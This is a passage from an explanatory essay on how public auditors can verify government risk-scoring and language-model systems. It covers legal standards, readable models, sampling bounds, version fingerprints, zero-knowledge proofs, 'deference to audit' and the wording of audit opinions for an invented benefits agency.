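Many government risk models may fall outside both rulings because an official takes the final decision, although this argument is weaker under EU law. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, explains that since a 2023 CJEU judgment, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If a court applied the same reasoning to a government agency, an auditor's figures on how often staff depart from the score would become legal evidence. The agency could still argue that selection for a check doesn't affect people significantly enough, which would be easier to defend if the check were a request for bank statements rather than a home visit.

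The French limit on self-revising algorithms would probably not stop an agency from retraining its model every year, as Rotterdam did, if officials control and validate each version. The duty to explain in detail how the model handled a person's case would be harder to meet if the model used 500 decision trees.

None of this gives an auditor a standard for how good an explanation has to be. Verma and colleagues note that the EU AI Act treats explainability as essential but contains no specific rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. They also stress that a system can be auditable without being explainable, because outsiders can test its data, logs and results. Caputo would base American law on this idea. Agencies would keep a file on each model's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their models properly. Such records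 and audits seem a better basis for trust than a list of reasons, although a person affected by a decision still needs reasons to contest it.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that institutions should use models people can read instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. An explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. With a short formula or a few rules, the calculation itself is the explanation. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

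Simple models can find fewer errors or miss more dangerous cases, which is the usual objection to them. In an older comparison that led to the pneumonia research by Caruana and colleagues, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The researchers still preferred the regression for real patients because they could not tell what else the network had learned besides the mistake about asthma. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model, of the same kind as Amsterdam's Smart Check, that did about as well as the best complex ones. The studies of COMPAS and of the 160 teams also found that simple models often lose little accuracy when predicting things about people's lives.

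There is less evidence that readable models help people notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices using a model. Those who could see its weights were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to process. Andrew Bell and colleagues found in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) that people sometimes understood complex models just as well as supposedly readable ones. OxRec's software was wrong for years even though its formula was public. The interpreter example applies even to the simplest model, since anyone can read a weight of 0.6 without knowing whether it is correct.

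Readable models make an auditor's work easier because she can recalculate a score by hand and see at once which variables count. It is therefore reasonable to require an agency that wants a complex model to prove that it beats the best readable one, as it sometimes will. If a complex model and a readable one each select 2,000 recipients and have hit rates of 15% and 12%, the readable one finds 60 fewer errors and sends 60 more people through a needless check, and those people might well prefer the complex model.

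## What outside verification cannot establish, and how to word the opinion

An auditor who has recalculated scores, read case files and compared groups will still have gaps in her evidence. More access to the model or its records could close some of them. Others would remain even with full access, because there are too few cases, the outcomes do not exist, or someone else has the power to act.

### What a clean test leaves open

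Suppose a program takes a million decisions a year, one per person. An auditor tests 3,000 of them at random and finds no mistakes. As with recalculated scores, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, here 0.1%, or up to 1,000 people. The exact bound is the rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

Lowering the bound to 100 people would take about 30,000 tests without a mistake. A single mistake among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1,600 people.

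Whether more access helps depends on how much work each test takes. The auditor can check the calculation by rerunning all one million logged cases with some computer time, which leaves no sampling error for that year. Finding out whether a payment was wrong still takes an investigation, however much access she has.

Small groups are harder to check. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a single parent, self-employed or born abroad, divide people into 1,024 (2^10) subgroups. If each characteristic applied to a fifth of the invented benefits agency's 100,000 recipients, independently of the others, only 56 subgroups would have at least 200 people, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%. The other 968 would contain about 32,000 people, and most of those subgroups would have about ten members or fewer.

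If the ten characteristics are the model's only inputs, an auditor with query access can enter an invented person for each subgroup and compare the scores. But she can't measure how often the model is wrong about self-employed single parents born abroad if the agency has investigated only three of them. Testing every subgroup at the 5% level would also produce about 51 "significant" differences by chance, and the computation is difficult, according to earlier work cited by Goyal and colleagues. Her report should therefore list the few subgroups she chose to test, so that readers know she did not test the rest.

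### Proving which version the auditor tested

The *Compliance Audit Standard* (2019) from INTOSAI, the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, warns that watching a procedure provides evidence only about the time it was watched, and that people may work differently while being watched. A test of a model likewise covers only one version on one date. Rotterdam retrained its welfare model every year, so a clean result for one year's model would not have covered the next.

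To connect a result to actual decisions, the auditor first needs a log that records each case's inputs, score, threshold, time, program version and any change a caseworker made. Developers often keep a different kind of log. Foalem and colleagues give the example of a project that recorded its model's average prediction error during training, which does little to explain why a particular person received a check.

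She also needs a version record of who changed what, when and why. Caputo wants it to cover retraining, new data sources and changes to how the program prepares its inputs or processes its outputs. It should also include any new threshold, because that changes who gets a check even if every weight stays the same.

An agency can protect these records with cryptographic fingerprints. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. Changing one weight from 0.571 to 0.512 produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The agency gives the auditor the fingerprint when it starts using a model. If the agency hands over the file a year later, she calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the original. The fingerprinted files should include the threshold and the code that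 prepares the data.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file is unchanged, but not that it is correct. A fingerprint of OxRec's software would have kept matching until someone repaired the errors. A match also does not show that the agency used this file for its decisions. The auditor tests this by replaying archived cases through the fingerprinted file. If the agency had used a model that scored even 1% of people differently, replaying 1,000 random cases would almost certainly reveal it.

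An agency that controls every answer an auditor receives could show her a different system from the one it runs, so she should compare some of the results with evidence from outside the agency, such as letters that recipients have kept. More access helps a great deal, especially if she can copy the logs directly from the computer that runs the model. But her findings still won't cover a version the agency installs after she leaves.

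### What a zero-knowledge proof can certify

Suppliers who want to keep their weights secret could offer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives two examples of such statements: that a particular model produced a given prediction from a particular input, and that a declared training procedure, applied to a particular dataset, produced the model's parameters.

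The supplier first commits to a model by publishing something like a fingerprint of it. The supplier's software then translates the calculation of a score into many additions and multiplications, and produces a proof that these steps are consistent with one another and with the committed model. The auditor's software checks the proof without seeing the weights. A supplier that used other weights would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

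Researchers have extended the method beyond single scores. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes ezDPS, a system that can prove that a hidden model reaches a minimum accuracy on public data. Another system, ZKAUDIT, first proves that the developer trained a model on a committed dataset and then lets an auditor check properties of the hidden data and weights. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), ZKAUDIT works for some models in practical use, including a recommendation model. In principle, a supplier could use such a system to prove how often its model selects women and men in a committed file.

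All of these proofs concern computations. If a developer labelled every repayment as fraud, it can still prove that it trained the model correctly on those labels. If a recipient's file wrongly lists three late forms, the proof for her score is still valid. A proof about the model also cannot establish that the agency achieves more by using it, because that depends on what staff would have done without it. A proof of accuracy on public data is little help to a benefits agency, because past investigations are not public.

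A public auditor with a legal right to see the weights usually doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because she can recalculate the scores herself. Such proofs are more promising when the supplier holds the model and the auditor has no power to inspect it, or when recipients want to check their own scores.

### Language models that agencies buy

Government agencies also buy large language models, which companies train on text for general use. Officials can use them to summarise files or draft decisions. Caputo cites a US government inventory for 2025 that lists 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds, 445 of them "high-impact". The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that selected agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Because the audit relied on inventories, documents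 and interviews, it shows how agencies manage these systems but not how often the systems' output is wrong.

An auditor of a welfare model can ask the agency for the training data, but an agency that buys a language model usually does not have that model's data. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, argues that the US government is unlikely to fully understand how such a model was trained. This matters legally because American agencies may not base a regulation on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. Courts are reluctant to probe officials' minds, so they examine the decision-making process, which is difficult if nobody at the agency knows what shaped the model. If the supplier disclosed the data, an auditor could search them, for example for her own test cases, but could never read them all.

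Suppliers also update their models, sometimes during an audit. When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the auditor cannot take its fingerprint and may have only a version name. She can submit the same archived letters every month and compare the results, but she first has to measure how much the results normally vary, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model marks letters as urgent or not, and running 500 letters twice on the same day changes the mark for 10 of them. If 45 marks have changed a month later, the supplier has almost certainly altered something. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes would remove much of this problem.

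Open-ended inputs are harder to test. The inspectors could list all of OxRec's 2.9 million combinations of inputs, but nobody can list every letter that an applicant might write. If the auditor tests 3,000 of last year's letters without finding a mistake, the bound of 0.1% applies to letters like those. It may not hold for letters in another language or letters containing a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

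Written output gives the auditor more to check than a score does. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) recounts that staff of two American federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, mentioned people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. An auditor can draw 300 drafted decisions at random and look up every quotation, person and legal provision. This check will reveal invented facts, but not whether the facts cited are the ones that led the model to its conclusion. Caputo suggests examining that by comparing the stated reasons with how the system behaves in similar cases.

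Human review is an unreliable safeguard. AUSPUBLAW quotes a warning that in appeals against agency decisions, a lazy reviewer could approve an AI ruling that a court cannot overturn, because American courts traditionally defer to lower decision-makers on questions of fact. Caputo recommends monitoring how quickly officials approve a system's recommendations and how often they reject them. An official who approves a ruling on a 60-page file after two minutes has not read the file, and the auditor can see the timing in the log without knowing anything about the model.

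### Mandate, skills, independence and power

Some limits come from the audit institution's mandate. Under INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the law that sets up an audit institution determines what it may examine. If the mandate covers only ministries, the institution cannot audit a city's model, even if a ministry uses the same software.

The audit team also needs the right skills. INTOSAI allows the team to hire outside experts, but it must obtain evidence of their competence and independence, and the audit institution alone remains responsible for the opinion. Someone on the institution's staff therefore has to understand the experts' work well enough to judge it. This may be difficult in a small institution, particularly since, as Brand and colleagues observe, the current audit standards were not developed with AI in mind.

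Independence can conflict with the need for expertise. An expert who knows a supplier's product well may have worked for the supplier or hope to. An agency's internal auditors know its systems, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not consider internal AI audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. An external auditor can use the internal auditors' work if she repeats part of it.

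Auditors' power to compel a remedy varies by country. Some supreme audit institutions are courts that can sanction officials, but many others can only make recommendations, check later whether the agency followed them and publish another report if it did not. An inspectorate may also have to wait for an agency to act. The probation service stopped using OxRec about seven months after the inspectors first reported the errors. More access would not have shortened that period, because the inspectors already had their evidence.

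### Should courts defer to an audited system?

Caputo's proposal would make audits matter more in court. American agencies must examine the relevant data and "articulate a satisfactory explanation" for what they do, as the law blog Notice & Comment puts it. Judges must set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) notes that scholars who study how hard this rule is to enforce have assumed humans make the decisions. Caputo fears that agencies using AI would satisfy the rule with plausible explanations written after the decision.

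Under what he calls "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a file on its system, stress-tested it, and had an independent party verify that it met the standards. Someone challenging the decision could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by citing a general distrust of AI.

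If an update to the system moved its outcomes by more than a preset threshold, changed which factors drive them, or affected some groups differently, the agency would have to update its file, announce the change and explain its likely effects. Caputo wants three layers of auditors: units within agencies, external government auditors, and a central reviewer for the systems with the greatest impact. He acknowledges that the internal units may lack independence and that the external auditors need more technical capacity.

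He also considers what a judge should do when a system fails. Cancelling every decision it contributed to could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw did not affect. Sending the matter back to the agency for repair may be better, though cancellation may be necessary if the system has systematically refused benefits to people entitled to them.

The proposal disadvantages people with unusual cases. A system that is right 99.9% of the time would easily qualify for the presumption, and the 0.1% of recipients it gets wrong would have to overcome it. They may belong to a subgroup too small for any audit to test, and few can afford an expert to search the agency's file for a flaw. The presumption would be fairer if a recipient could defeat it by showing that the system was wrong about her, without having to explain what went wrong inside it.

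Judges could also end up checking paperwork. Caputo admits that most of his safeguards are procedural. His list of contents for the file includes accuracy and error rates, but no comparison with random selection or with experienced staff, so an agency could earn deference for a model that adds nothing. He also warns that the proposal works only if the cost of audits grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, he writes, the file becomes one more layer of bureaucracy.

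A narrower presumption would be easier to defend. Judges could apply it only to what the auditor tested, in the version of the model she tested, and only until the model changes significantly. Auditors would then need to state the scope of their opinions precisely.

### Levels of assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's opinion gives its reader. According to INTOSAI, it can never be absolute. Reasonable assurance is high, and the auditor words it positively, saying that in her opinion the program follows the approved design. Limited assurance requires less work, and she words it negatively, saying that she has found nothing to suggest that the program departs from the design. A reader could easily take the two sentences to mean the same thing, so the report should explain how much work the auditor did.

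Inspecting documents and analysing figures is normally enough for limited assurance. Reasonable assurance normally requires the auditor to combine most of the available techniques, including re-performance. INTOSAI also cautions that interviews and questionnaires alone are usually insufficient. An audit based on an agency's own description of its model therefore cannot support a positive opinion on how the program works.

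If the auditor finds problems, or cannot get the evidence she needs, she has to modify the opinion. How she modifies it depends on whether the problem is material, meaning that it could influence readers' decisions, and whether it is pervasive, meaning that it affects the subject as a whole. INTOSAI considers how many citizens are affected and how vulnerable they are, as well as the money involved. An error that costs 50 welfare recipients €20 each can therefore be material.

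| What the auditor finds | Example | Opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough evidence and no material problem | Every recalculated score matches the design | Unmodified |
| A material problem in one part | The program miscalculates scores for self-employed recipients only | Qualified ("except for") |
| Material problems throughout | The program uses an unapproved formula for nearly everyone | Adverse |
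| Not enough evidence about one part | One office has lost its logs | Qualified |
| Not enough evidence about the subject as a whole | Nobody can establish which version produced the scores | Disclaimer (no opinion) |

These standard opinions suit claims that a program follows its design and treats groups lawfully. Performance audits usually cover whether a model predicts well or improves results. In a performance audit, the auditor does not need to give a standard opinion if she explains how her evidence leads to her conclusion.

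### Four statements for the invented agency

Suppose an auditor examines the benefits agency whose model selects 2,000 of its 100,000 recipients. She writes a separate statement for each claim, because a single verdict such as "the algorithm passed the audit" would invite readers to assume that all four claims are true. On the claim that the system computes what officials approved, she has enough evidence for reasonable assurance:

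> In our opinion, version 4.2 of the selection model calculated the scores of 1 March 2026, in all material respects, according to the design that the director approved on 12 January 2026. We recalculated all 100,000 scores with our own program and found no differences. The fingerprint of the model file matched the one the agency gave us in January. This opinion does not cover other versions, the accuracy of recipients' records or the quality of the design.

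The auditor doesn't need a margin of error because she recalculated every score. If she had recalculated only 3,000 at random, she would have to add that up to about 100 recipients could still have a wrong score.

For the claim that the model predicts well, she reports the numbers:

> Between 1 March and 30 June 2026, investigators found a payment error for 300 of the 2,000 recipients selected by version 4.2 of the model (15%). They found one for 50 of 1,000 recipients drawn at random (5%, with a margin of 1.4 percentage points). Both groups received the same checks, and investigators did not know who belonged to which. We conclude that in this period, checks of recipients selected by the model were more than twice as likely to find an error as checks of recipients drawn at random. This conclusion does not cover the model's results after 30 June, or fraud, since many errors are honest mistakes.

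The auditor can be confident only of "more than twice as often", because the true random rate could be as high as 6.4%. The agency would probably prefer "three times as often", which is the best estimate. It may quote that figure if it includes the margin of error.

On lawful treatment, she gives limited assurance with an exception:

> We compared selection rates by sex, age and country of birth for the selection of 1 March 2026, using counts from the national statistics office. Except for the difference by country of birth, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 4.2 unlawfully disadvantaged any of these groups. The model selected 800 of 20,000 recipients born abroad (4%) and 1,200 of 80,000 others (1.5%), and the agency has not justified this difference. We did not examine religion or disability, combinations of characteristics, or how staff treated people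 after selection. A court may reach a different conclusion.

The auditor has to judge whether "except for" is strong enough. If she thinks the unexplained difference undermines the whole selection, she should give an adverse opinion instead. She should not leave out the list of untested characteristics to shorten the statement, because a reader might then assume she had found no disadvantage for disabled people.

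For the claim that the model improves results, she cannot give an opinion:

> We do not express an opinion on whether the model improves the agency's results. Before the agency introduced it in 2023, experienced staff chose which files to check, but the agency kept no record of what those checks found. It has not let staff choose any files since. We therefore have no evidence of what staff would have achieved without the model, and our comparison with random selection does not provide any. We recommend that the agency let staff choose 1,000 files in 2027 and record the results.

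More access would not have helped, because the records don't exist. The agency should not present the disclaimer as a clean result, and critics should not cite it as proof that the model is useless. If an audit norm required the agency to evaluate the model, the auditor has all the evidence she needs to report the missing evaluation as a breach.

An auditor should respond differently when the evidence exists but the agency withholds it. For financial audits, IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist from INTOSAI's development body, contains the rule that an auditor must turn down an assignment if management's restrictions would force her to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires her to take it. An auditor who is free to choose which models she examines could apply the same rule. If the law requires her to proceed, she should disclaim the opinion and state exactly what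 she asked for, when she asked and who refused.
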